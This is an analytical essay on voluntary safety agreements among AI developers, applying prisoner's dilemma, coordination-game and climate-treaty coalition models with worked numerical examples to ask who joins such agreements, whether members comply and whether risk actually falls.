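# Voluntary safety agreements among AI developers: who joins, and whether the agreements hold

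## Why firms and states would sign a safety agreement, and why they might not

A voluntary safety agreement is a joint promise by AI developers, whether firms or states, to take costly safety steps that no authority can force them to take. These steps, called restraint, include slower development, more testing and delayed releases. Developers that join the agreement are members, and the rest are outsiders. For example, six companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. States have made such agreements too. At a Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries agreed to a declaration on open and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*.

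Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law binds everyone it covers, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. A treaty falls between the two, since states choose whether to ratify it but are legally bound once they have. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such treaties and noted that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A policy that one firm adopts alone, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's own rules for testing and safeguarding its models), is also voluntary, but it commits nobody else, and the firm can rewrite it without breaking a promise to a rival.

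Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), three researchers then at OpenAI, gave an early account of why developers might want a joint promise. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, they argued that competition can push AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. Restraint takes money and time, can forfeit the advantage of being first, and sometimes means not building a lucrative product at all. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the likeliest reason was that regulation, liability and informed customers have raised the minimum acceptable level of safety. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI, where buyers can hardly judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on third parties. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation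 on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, stressed that companies can cooperate on precautions while competing in everything else.

### The problem in two tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, face a disaster that would harm both of them. Each can either restrain its development or race, which means developing at full speed. A developer that restrains loses 4 points, but its restraint makes the disaster less likely, which is worth 3 points to A and 3 points to B. The numbers are illustrative. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

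| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both restrain, each receives 6 points of protection, gives up 4 and keeps 2. But if B restrains, A does better by racing, because it still receives 3 points of protection and gives up nothing. This is called free riding. If B races, A also does better by racing, because it ends with 0 rather than −1. The same holds for B, so both race and end with 0, although both could have had 2. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

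The only Nash equilibrium in the table is the cell in which both developers race. In a Nash equilibrium, neither developer can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. The cell in which both restrain is better for everyone, but it is not an equilibrium because either developer gains a point by switching to racing.

The payoffs change if restraint by one developer alone protects nobody, which would be the case if the danger depended on the most advanced system in the world, whoever built it. Restraint still loses a developer 4 points, and joint restraint is still worth 6 points to each developer.

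| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

A's best choice now depends on B's. If B restrains, A gets 2 by restraining and 0 by racing, so it restrains. If B races, A would lose 4 points by restraining and gain nothing, so it races. The table therefore has two Nash equilibria, one with joint restraint and one with joint racing. This kind of coordination game is often called a stag hunt.

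An agreement has to do more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the coordination game. Askell and colleagues compared the expected payoff of each choice given *p*, the probability that the other side will cooperate. In the coordination game, A expects 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) from restraint and 0 from racing, so restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds two thirds. A credible promise from B could be enough to raise A's confidence above that level. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3*p* − 1 from restraint and 3*p* from racing, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B. A promise alone can't change that, so the agreement also needs something that shifts the payoffs by more than one point, such as a side payment for restraint or a penalty for racing.

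Trust is one of five factors that Askell and colleagues listed as favourable to cooperation. The other four correspond to A's payoffs in the four cells of the table: a high payoff from joint restraint, a small loss from restraining alone, a small gain from racing alone, and a bad outcome when everyone races. Industries have tried to shift these payoffs by regulating themselves, with uneven results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because the nuclear scheme is backed by an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions, in which case its success did not depend on voluntary commitment alone.

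Repetition can also help. Suppose the developers play the first table repeatedly, and B restrains until A races once, after which B races forever. If A races, it gains one point now but loses two in every later round. A therefore does better by restraining if it values a point in the next round at more than a third of a point today. For this reason, Askell and colleagues thought that one-shot tables make the prospects look worse than they are, but they warned that if AI progress is very fast, the real situation may resemble a single round, with no time for retaliation. In the tables, a developer either restrains or races and its rival can tell which, but in practice restraint comes in degrees and a breach may be hard to recognise.

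It is also unclear which table fits AI. A reward for being first can turn the coordination game in the second table into a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm that raced alone took more than 2 points of business from its restrained rival, racing would again be the better choice whatever the rival did. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but conceded that latecomers do better in many markets.

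### Joining, complying and lowering risk

Who joins an agreement, whether the members comply, and whether the agreement lowers risk are separate questions, and success on one can hide failure on another. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers can sign a promise of restraint, because signing alone requires them to give up nothing, and then both race. Membership is complete, but the danger is unchanged. Two developers might also promise to run tests that each already runs. Membership and compliance are then both perfect, but the danger is still unchanged. In the coordination game, every member may restrain itself fully without lowering the danger, because a single outsider races.

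An agreement should be judged against what the same developers would have done without it. A firm that would have delayed its release anyway does not improve safety by promising to delay it, unless the promise reassures other firms enough that they delay theirs.

### Why developers weigh the same danger differently

The tables give both developers the same payoffs. Real developers differ, and the 3 points of protection in the first table conceal several things that can vary from one to the next. A developer's risk preference is how much it would give up to lower the chance of catastrophe. It combines the probability the developer believes in, the loss it expects to bear and its aversion to gambles. A rough formula for the value of restraint to a developer is

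value = Δ*p* × *L* × *k*

where Δ*p* is the amount by which the developer believes its restraint lowers the probability of disaster, *L* is the loss the developer itself would suffer, and *k* is a mark-up for dislike of gambles. A developer with *k* = 1 cares only about the average loss; one with *k* = 3 would pay three times the average loss to be rid of the risk. (A fuller theory would not treat aversion as a fixed multiplier, but the simplification does no harm here.) Acting alone, the developer restrains if this value exceeds its cost of restraint, meaning the profit, lead or security it would lose by holding back.

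Suppose two developers each have 100 points at stake and would lose 4 points by showing restraint. A believes its restraint would lower the probability of disaster by 1 percentage point, and it strongly dislikes gambles (*k* = 3). B believes its restraint would lower the probability by 3 percentage points, and it is indifferent to gambles (*k* = 1). Restraint is worth 3 points to each of them, less than the 4 they would lose, so both race. An observer who saw only their conduct could not tell that their beliefs and attitudes to risk differ.

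Then a new study convinces both that the true reduction is 2 percentage points. Restraint is now worth 6 points to A, which begins to restrain, and 2 points to B, which keeps racing. Although they now agree about the facts, they act differently for the first time, because the study changed their beliefs but not their willingness to gamble. Shared research on AI risk may therefore align developers' forecasts without aligning their decisions. It can even make restraint less attractive to a developer that learns the danger is smaller than it thought.

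The loss a developer bears can be far smaller than the loss to the world. A company cannot pay out more than it has, and Askell and colleagues noted that this limit may lead companies to give too little weight to the most extreme outcomes. A government has citizens to protect, so it may count much more of the damage.

The cost of restraint is separate from risk preference. A firm whose next model is a year from completion can promise a six-month pause on releases at almost no cost, so its signature is little evidence of how much it fears a catastrophe. Patience is also separate, because restraint costs money now and the protection may come years later. If A's 6 points of protection arrive in five years and A discounts the future at 10 percent a year, they are worth about 3.7 points today, which is less than the 4 points that restraint costs. A would race after all, even though its beliefs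 and its aversion to gambles have not changed. Formal work on AI races treats patience separately for this reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into discounting, the harm that each developer's hazard does to others, and the contest for the prize.

Differences in how companies judge the danger can undermine cooperation even among those that want it. Askell and colleagues pointed out that if one company sees little danger, its more cautious rivals will expect it to race and will expect more harm if it gets ahead. A cautious developer may then decide not to restrain itself, and outsiders will be unable to tell that it is cautious.

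### Shared and private hazard

Who a disaster harms determines how much a developer depends on others. A private hazard is a disaster that harms only the developer who took the risk, such as a ruinous lawsuit over a faulty product. A shared hazard harms every developer, whoever causes it.

The developer in the earlier example values full protection at 6 points and gives up 4 points by showing restraint. Under a private hazard, its own restraint provides full protection, so it gains 2 points on net whatever its rival does. Under a shared hazard to which both developers contribute equally, its restraint is worth only 3 points, so it loses 1 point on net, as in the first table. If the most advanced system alone determines the hazard, as in the second table, one developer's restraint may provide no protection. A cautious developer therefore needs others to show restraint only when the hazard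 is shared.

Companies still compete even when unsafe development endangers only the company that chooses it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and immediately earns it more points. If both companies choose unsafe development, each earns 2.0 points, compared with 1.0 if both choose safe development. The only drawback is a risk of disaster that builds up for the company that makes the unsafe choice. A cautious company can therefore stay safe whatever its rival does, but it may well lose the race.

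Much of the literature treats the gravest AI risks as shared. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both firms in its model. In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments and companies jointly declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This is a diplomatic statement rather than proof, and in many real accidents some of the harm will be shared and some will fall only on the firm responsible. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened at one site but damaged trust in the whole industry, which responded by founding its own inspectorate.

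When a hazard is shared, safety acts as a public good, which benefits everyone and excludes nobody. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect developers to supply too little of it, because whoever acts bears the burden while everyone shares the benefits. They allow that a state with enough at stake may provide safety on its own, even if others benefit without contributing. In the first table, this would happen if A valued the protection from its own restraint at 5 points instead of 3. A would then show restraint without any agreement, and B would have even less reason to sign one.

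### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists have used coalition models, mostly in work on environmental treaties, to calculate how many parties would join an agreement when each pursues its own gain. These models are useful for studying membership, but they commonly assume that members comply. Race models follow developers' choices over time and can show when restraint is in a firm's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh, for instance, find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, that racing and pacing (holding capability to what safety work can support) are both possible at intermediate levels, and that pacing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is high. Their result does not show which hazard level the real industry faces.

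In evolutionary models, developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move, and the model traces whether restraint spreads or dies out. Stochastic stability analysis adds rare mistakes, which can single out one equilibrium when a game has several, as the game in the second table does. Its predictions concern the very long run, which may be longer than AI developers have.

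Experiments test whether players behave as the models predict, but usually with small stakes and rules far simpler than the real ones. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that language models adopt more extreme strategies than people do in idealised AI races, which makes them doubtful substitutes for human subjects. Only the record of agreements signed since 2023 covers actual developers with real money at risk, but it is short and cannot directly show what the signatories would have done if they had not signed.

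## How many join when all developers are alike: coalition models

The standard coalition model, which economists developed for climate treaties, is a two-stage game. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose their emissions to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider maximises its own. The same game can describe AI developers if restraint replaces emission cuts. When the developers are identical, it predicts how many join but not which ones.

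### When membership is stable

The usual test of whether an agreement will last comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied firms that jointly cut output to raise the price. Outsiders sell at the same high price without cutting their own output, so they always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed this problem in 1950, writing that firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". A member may still prefer to stay, because leaving would lower the price.

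Let M(*k*) be the payoff of each member when *k* developers have joined, and O(*k*) the payoff of each outsider. The agreement is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving:

O(*k* − 1) ≤ M(*k*)

It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining:

M(*k* + 1) ≤ O(*k*)

An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a stable cartel always exists when the number of identical firms is finite. In the proof, a cartel starts with one member, and outsiders join one at a time as long as they gain by joining. Each newcomer gained by joining, so none would gain by leaving, and the process must stop at the latest when every firm has joined. The proof does not determine how large the cartel will be. In their worked example, only a cartel of three is stable, whether the industry has four firms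 or four hundred.

### Six identical developers

Suppose there are six developers. When one restrains itself, it loses 3.5 points, and each of the six, including itself, gains 1 point. A developer outside the agreement never restrains itself, because it would lose 3.5 points to gain 1. Members also count the gains to other members. In an agreement with *k* members, one member's restraint gives the members *k* points in total, so they restrain themselves only if *k* is greater than 3.5. With three or fewer members, no developer restrains itself and everyone gets 0.

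| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total | A member that leaves would get | An outsider that joins would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | – | 15 | 5 | – |

Take the agreement of four. If a member left, the other three would stop restraining and the deserter would get 0 instead of 0.5, so the agreement is internally stable. If an outsider joined, it would get 1.5 instead of 4, so the agreement is externally stable too. Five members are too many, because one of them could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5. With six members, a deserter would get 5 instead of 2.5. Three members are too few, because a fourth would gain half a point by joining. (Agreements of two or fewer also pass the test, but only because nobody gains or loses anything by moving.)

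The stable agreement yields 10 points in total, compared with 15 if all six restrained. The two outsiders receive 8 of the 10. Adding developers would not increase membership. In an industry of sixty, four would still join and the other fifty-six would free ride.

### Why large agreements tend to achieve little

The classic results are just as discouraging. Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. According to a review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Barrett's paper and one by Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) showed that typically only two or three countries join without an additional incentive. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), *Stable International Environmental Agreements*, solved a version of the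 model in which members act first and outsiders respond. With more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four members, and at that size the members' welfare is close to its lowest.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. The limit of four applies when benefits and damages are quadratic, so each extra unit of emissions brings a country less benefit and does more damage than the one before. The six-developer example is linear and treats restraint as all-or-nothing, so its stable agreement can be any size, depending on how much a developer gives up by restraining itself.

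Other models let restraint vary by degree. In Barrett (2013), *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, all countries benefit equally from each unit of emissions cut, but each additional unit costs more to cut than the previous one. If a unit is worth 1 point to every country and cutting *q* units costs *q*²/2 points, a country acting alone cuts 1 unit, while each of *k* treaty members cuts *k* units. No more than three countries join. With 20 countries, the total cut is 20 units without a treaty and 26 with a treaty of three, but cutting 400 units would be best for the countries jointly.

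Some of these models allow large agreements, but mostly when little is at stake. In the six-developer example, if restraint costs each developer 1.5 points, two join, and the six together obtain 9 of the 27 points available from full cooperation. If it costs 5.5 points, all six join and obtain the full amount available, which is only 3 points. A member stays because the others would stop restraining themselves if it left, and they would stop only if restraint were barely worthwhile for them in the first place. *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2022) describes a similar result, known as the paradox of cooperation: when members act first, larger agreements become stable but improve welfare little.

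Osmani and Tol point out that the standard model cannot explain agreements with many members, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett's explanation is that the protocol's trade restrictions changed the payoffs, turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

### Ways to enlarge the agreement

A participation threshold is the most direct remedy. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if all six developers sign. If the other five have signed, the sixth gets 2.5 points by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. Every developer is pivotal, meaning its decision determines whether the agreement takes effect.

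But suppose one developer refuses anyway. The five signatories would get 0 each if they cancelled and 1.5 each if they waived the threshold, so they would do better to go ahead, and the developer that refused would then get 5. If it expects this, the threat to cancel will not persuade it to join. A threshold of four is credible, because three developers would lose half a point each by restraining without a fourth, but it does not increase membership, because four would have joined without it.

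Barrett's definition of a self-enforcing treaty rules out such empty threats. It requires that no member wants to leave, no outsider wants to join, and the members do not want to change the treaty's terms. The threat to race forever after a single breach, which sustained restraint in the repeated game between two developers, is also less credible because both would be better off returning to joint restraint once the breach had happened.

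A threshold can still work if the signatories find it hard to waive. Suppose the payoffs in the table accrue evenly over a year. A developer that holds out gets nothing until the others waive the threshold, and then receives benefits at twice the rate it would have had as a member. Holding out is therefore better than joining only if the others waive the threshold within six months. If renegotiating it took longer than that, all six developers would join, provided that each expected the rest to sign.

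Another remedy is to require less of each member. Suppose six developers face the same benefits and costs as the countries in Barrett's model. Together they do best when each supplies 6 units of restraint, for a total of 108 points. If members always choose what is best for the members as a whole, only three developers join and the total for all six is 57 points. If the agreement instead requires only half of what would be best for its members, all six stay in. Each supplies 3 units and gets 13.5 points. If one left, the other five would supply 2.5 units each and the one that left would get 13 points. The total is 81 points, which is higher than under the stricter agreement because more developers join.

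A modest target also keeps members in only if they believe that it will stay modest after somebody leaves. If one developer did leave, though, the remaining five would gain by doubling their restraint to 5 units each, and the deserter would then get 25.5 points.

The standard test assumes that a member considering leaving expects all the others to stay. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2002), in *International Environmental Agreements*, assumed instead that countries anticipate how others will respond to their departure, and found that stable agreements can then be much larger.

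In the six-developer example, foresight makes no difference when each member loses 3.5 points through restraint. A developer that leaves the full agreement expects one more departure, but still ends up with 4 points instead of 2.5. If each member loses only 1.5 points, foresight raises the stable number from two to six. Each of the six members gets 4.5 points. A developer that left would get 5 at first, but only 4 once another member left too. Departures would stop there, because anyone who left an agreement of four would set off one more departure and end up with 2 points instead of 2.5. Foresight therefore helps most when members lose little through restraint, and only if each developer believes that others would leave after it did.

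Grabisch and colleagues found that charging countries for leaving can also lead to larger agreements. With restraint at 3.5 points, an exit charge of 2.5 points would keep all six developers in once they had joined. It would not attract a fifth developer to an agreement of four, because that developer's payoff would still fall from 4 points to 1.5 if it joined.

Anwar, Bruno and colleagues (2024) showed in *Efficient Public Good Provision Between and Within Groups* how contributors could become pivotal without any agreement. In their model, groups act one after another without knowing their exact place in the sequence, and each group sees what some of its predecessors contributed. If anyone fails to contribute, every later group stops contributing. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if contributions are valuable enough. With six developers acting in three pairs, each of which sees only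 the pair before it, this requires that each developer give up no more than 2 points by showing restraint. Developers would also have to be unsure who had already acted, which seems unlikely when they announce their releases.

### Known and unknown thresholds for catastrophe

In all these examples, each developer's restraint adds a fixed or gradually changing benefit. A catastrophe may instead have a threshold. Suppose all six developers must restrain themselves to prevent a disaster that would take *L* points off each one's payoff in the table. A developer that left the full agreement would gain 2.5 points but bring on the disaster, so it stays if *L* exceeds 2.5. The other five signatories could not waive this loss the way they could waive a clause in an agreement.

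This turns the free-riding problem into a coordination game. As in the two-developer version, everyone might still race, so an agreement is useful for getting them all to hold back together.

Uncertainty about the threshold can undo this. Suppose the number of developers that must restrain is equally likely to be anything from one to six. One departure from the full agreement then raises the chance of disaster by only a sixth. If *L* is 10, a developer that leaves gains 2.5 points and loses 1.7 on average, so each has reason to leave. Yet if everyone races, each developer loses 10 points.

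The extra danger can make the agreement smaller. Each developer's restraint is now worth about 2.7 points to every developer, so two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile for the group. The stable agreement therefore has two members, compared with four when there was no risk of disaster. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a climate model with random tipping points, where the stable coalition shrinks as the temperature rises. The regions in that model differ from one another, however, so the cause may not be the same.

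Barrett worked out an example with 20 countries that must cut 600 units in total, or 30 each, to avert a catastrophe. Averting it is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 points. But if the others do their share, a country would rather free ride unless it would lose at least 420.5 points from the catastrophe. Above that level, a treaty can coordinate all 20.

Suppose the countries know only that the threshold lies somewhere between 590 and 610 units. To be safe, they must cut 610 units, or 30.5 each. This is still worthwhile for the group if the loss is at least 55 points. But a country that cuts slightly less than its share saves about 29.5 points for each unit it trims, while raising the chance of catastrophe by only a twentieth per unit. It therefore does its full share only if the loss is at least 590 points. Barrett's published figure is 8,703, because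 his formula multiplies the loss by the number of countries, which the payoffs in his model do not seem to justify. The two calculations are closer when the uncertainty is greater. For a threshold between 450 and 750 units, the required loss is about 10,950 points by the calculation used here and 13,323 in Barrett's table. In both calculations, greater uncertainty makes cooperation much harder to sustain.

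Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If countries are risk-neutral, they base their decisions on the average loss. Barrett and Dannenberg later ran a laboratory test of the prediction that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty about the threshold is small and fails when it is large.

AI developers seem closer to the uncertain case, because nobody knows how much capability would be too much. Fudenberg and Koh measure danger by how far the leading system exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate. Real developers would have to estimate that threshold, and if they were unsure of it, each could conclude that a further small increase in capability was probably safe.

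### How far the climate models apply to AI

No published study appears to have used internal and external stability to calculate how many AI developers would join an agreement, so the predictions about coalition size apply to AI only by analogy. The closest work either assumes who the members are or has only two players. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China sign, then asks when the limits should be relaxed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. In the two-player model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the front-runner agrees to a moratorium if the loss from catastrophe is large enough relative to its loss from coming second.

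The small number of leading developers is probably the most hopeful difference. d'Aspremont and colleagues concluded that stability depends on how much one departure changes everyone's payoffs. A departure changes them more in an industry of six developers than in a world of nearly two hundred countries. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds that partners and violations are easier to identify when there are few labs, although each deal still takes considerable effort to negotiate and verify. More labs could also increase the underlying danger. In the calibrated cases of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, total risk rises as labs are added, even where each lab devotes a smaller share of its computing power to research.

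The prize for winning an AI race is harder to fit into models of climate treaties, because a developer that races while others pause may win most of the market. A country that stays out of a climate treaty benefits from others' cuts but does not usually take over their economies.

This makes desertion more tempting, but it can also make the threat to cancel credible. Suppose each restraining member in the six-developer example loses 2 points of business whenever anyone races. If one developer stayed out, the other five would get −0.5 each by going ahead, so they would cancel. A developer that openly leaves the full agreement therefore gets 0, rather than the 2.5 it would get by staying, so the full agreement is stable.

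That result holds only if the others notice the departure and respond before the developer that left has a lead they can't overcome. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore judges an agreement's stability partly by how much defecting first improves a side's chance of winning the race.

Members may also desert in secret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries could sign an agreement and continue development in classified programmes or private companies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of two countries that can agree to pause AI development. They can sustain the pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

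Sustaining a pause becomes harder with time, because growing computing power shortens the time a cheat needs to reach the frozen frontier and leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's illustrative example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Matching, verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. An agreement that is stable when signed may therefore become unstable later, even if no developer's attitude to risk has changed.

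## Who joins when developers weigh risk and cost differently

When developers differ in what they gain from restraint and what it costs them, a coalition model can predict which of them join. Suppose each act of restraint lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.01, whoever performs it. A developer that puts its loss from a catastrophe at 300 points gains 3 points from every act, and one that puts its loss at 50 points gains half a point.

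### Six unlike developers

Six developers, A to F, gain 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 points from each act of restraint. A developer that restrains itself loses 3.5 points. As before, members restrain themselves if their combined gain from one act exceeds this loss. Outsiders never do, because even A would lose 3.5 points to gain 3.

An agreement between A and B, the two most worried developers, is stable. Together they gain 5 points from each act of restraint, so both restrain themselves, which leaves A with 2.5 points and B with 0.5. If either left, the other would stop restraining itself and both would get 0. No outsider wants to join. C gets 2 outside the agreement but would get −0.5 as a third member, and E gets 1 outside but would get −2 as a third member.

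No other agreement that produces any restraint is stable. E and F would lose by belonging even if all six developers restrained themselves, because they would gain 3 points and give up 3.5. C and D gain more than they give up only when at least four developers restrain themselves. Without E and F, those four must be A, B, C and D. But C would leave that group, because the other three gain 6 points from each act and would keep restraining themselves without it.

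The differences between the developers reduce membership. If all six gained the average amount, 1.33 points from each act, three would join and the six would receive 13.5 points in total. With their unequal gains, two join and the total is 9 points.

Whether a developer joins depends as much on its costs as on how worried it is. Suppose B's cost rises to 4.5 points because it has a product nearly ready for sale, but its view of the danger doesn't change. A and B still gain 5 points together from each act of restraint, so the agreement still requires B to restrain itself, and B ends up with −0.5 points. B therefore leaves, and A stops restraining itself. No other agreement can replace this one, because C, D, E and F have no more reason to join than before.

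### Paying others to join

A side payment can change this. If B's cost is 4.5 points, A could pay B half a point to stay and still keep 2 points. If B's cost is 3.5 points again, payments can also bring in a third member.

| | Gain from each act | Agreement of A and B | A, B and C, no payments | If it left A, B and C | A, B and C, with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
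| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 (outside) | −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 2 (outside) | 3 (outside) | – | 3 (outside) |
| E and F, each | 0.5 | 1 (outside) | 1.5 (outside) | – | 1.5 (outside) |
| Total for all six | 8 | 9 | 13.5 | – | 13.5 |

Without payments, C would leave the agreement of three because it gets −0.5 points inside and 2 outside. B would leave too, because A and C gain 4 points together and would continue the agreement without it. To keep both in, A must pay 2.5 points to C and 1.5 to B, just enough to match what each would get by leaving. A keeps 1.5 points and has no reason to leave, because B and C gain only 3 points together and would end the agreement without it. D, E and F still do better outside.

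The agreement among A, B and C holds once it exists, but A would not propose it, because A gets only 1.5 points from it and 2.5 from an agreement with B alone. In the two-member agreement, B needed no payment to stay because the agreement would end if it left. Once C joins, B does need a payment, because it can threaten to leave and let the others carry on.

A would do better to recruit E than C, even though E cares less and requires a larger payment. E needs 3 points to join. But A and E together gain 3.5 points from each act, which only equals the cost, so B remains indispensable and needs no payment. If E gained 0.4 points instead of 0.5, the joint gain would fall below the cost. If A pays 2 of the 3 points and B pays 1, A ends up with 3.5 points and B with 1.5, and both do better than they would without E. The best recruit may therefore be a developer that cares too little to replace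 another member in sustaining the agreement.

### What models of unlike countries find

Economists have studied the same problem for climate treaties. Most long believed that differences between countries make agreements smaller unless countries can pay one another. Members choose the emissions that are best for the group, so some would do better by leaving. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge (2008) compared models with and without such payments and found that differences have little effect on the scope of cooperation if there are no payments, or if countries differ only in what it costs them to cut emissions.

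Large agreements can form without payments between members, but they may achieve little. In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2012) let countries differ both in what they gain from emitting and in the damage they suffer. Without payments, large agreements were stable only if they included countries that gain a lot from emitting and suffer little damage, and such countries contribute hardly anything. A small agreement among the countries that matter was always better than a large one that included these low contributors. They concluded that a large agreement might do better only if members could pay one another.

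Finus and McGinty (2015) were more optimistic in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*. Their model resembles Barrett's treaty of three, but lets countries' benefits and costs differ in any way. Without payments between countries, more than three can join only if those that benefit most also have the lowest costs. The countries that do much of the work then get much of the benefit, so they need no compensation.

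In their example, ten countries all join without payments. Two of them together receive 84 percent of the benefits and have costs about a thousand times lower than the rest. Total effort is 2.4 times what it would be without an agreement, and the total payoff is about 50 percent higher. The eight small countries join because the two large ones then take the small countries' losses into account too. But the figures imply that the two large countries supply more than 99 percent of the effort, and that an agreement between those two alone would secure more than 90 percent of the gain. The example shows that every country may join, but it is close to Pavlova and de Zeeuw's point about countries that hardly matter.

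Payments between members make large agreements much easier to sustain. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007) assumes that members can share their gains. An agreement then holds if the members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get if it alone left. In the six-developer example, A, B and C together receive 7.5 points and need 6 to stay, leaving 1.5 to spare. In one of McGinty's simulations of 20 unlike nations, with a benefit-cost ratio of one, stable agreements closed 47 percent of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation and obtained 72 percent of the possible gain in payoffs. For identical nations, the figures were 5 percent and 9 percent.

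Finus and McGinty explained when payments between countries help. Without an agreement, each country increases its effort until another unit would cost as much as it is worth to that country. Countries that benefit little therefore leave cheap measures undone, and countries that benefit more can pay them to take those measures. If all countries benefit equally, there are no such cheap measures left to pay for, and only three countries join, however much their costs differ. If two countries receive 65 and 30 percent of the benefits and the others share the rest, payments can keep every country in the agreement, whatever their costs.

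One very worried member can have the same effect among the six developers. If A paid C, D, E and F to join and left B outside, it would pay them 11 points in total and keep half a point. Nobody would leave, and the total for all six would be 22.5 points. But A would prefer its agreement with B, so the largest agreement that payments can sustain may be one that nobody will pay for.

The journal version of Finus and McGinty's paper, *The anti-paradox of cooperation* (2019), kept the main results but changed the subtitle from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!" The added caution seems right. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and a co-author studied two types of country with quadratic benefits and damages. They also found that payments enlarged agreements, but only by drawing in countries that suffer less damage, and the larger agreement reduced emissions very little. In the six-developer example,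 by contrast, restraint by an unworried developer protects the others just as much as restraint by A. Whether that restraint is worth paying for depends on how dangerous the developer would otherwise be. Paying a developer far behind the leaders might achieve almost nothing.

Payments may matter more if safety depends on the least careful developer. Caparrós and Finus (2016) examined public goods of this kind, such as measures against money laundering. They found that parties need an agreement only if they differ, because identical parties already have reason to match one another. Without payments, the agreement fails because the parties that care little set a low standard for everyone. With well-designed payments, all parties may join.

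Differences can also help when some parties regard restraint as harmful. One state might welcome slower AI development while another fears losing the medicines that faster development would bring. *Agreeing on public goods or bads* (Ansink and Weikard, 2023) models goods that benefit some parties and hurt others. In this model, an agreement including everyone is stable unless the parties are nearly identical. Its members avoid a wasteful contest in which some work to increase the good and others to reduce it.

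### How aversion to gambles changes membership

So far, each developer has cared only about its average loss. An agreement can collapse if a developer becomes more averse to gambles. Suppose A's beliefs and possible loss stay the same, but it comes to dislike gambles more, so that each act of restraint is worth 3.6 points to it instead of 3. A, already the most worried developer, will now restrain itself even if nobody else does. B gets 0.5 points inside the agreement but could get 2 by leaving, so it leaves, and the number of developers that restrain themselves falls from two to one. A could prevent this by giving B 1.5 points.

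Bramoullé and Treich (2009), in *Can Uncertainty Alleviate the Commons Problem?*, studied what risk-averse polluters do without an agreement. Each pollutes less when the damage is uncertain, to reduce its risk. Since polluters otherwise emit too much, this can leave them better off than if they knew the damage for certain.

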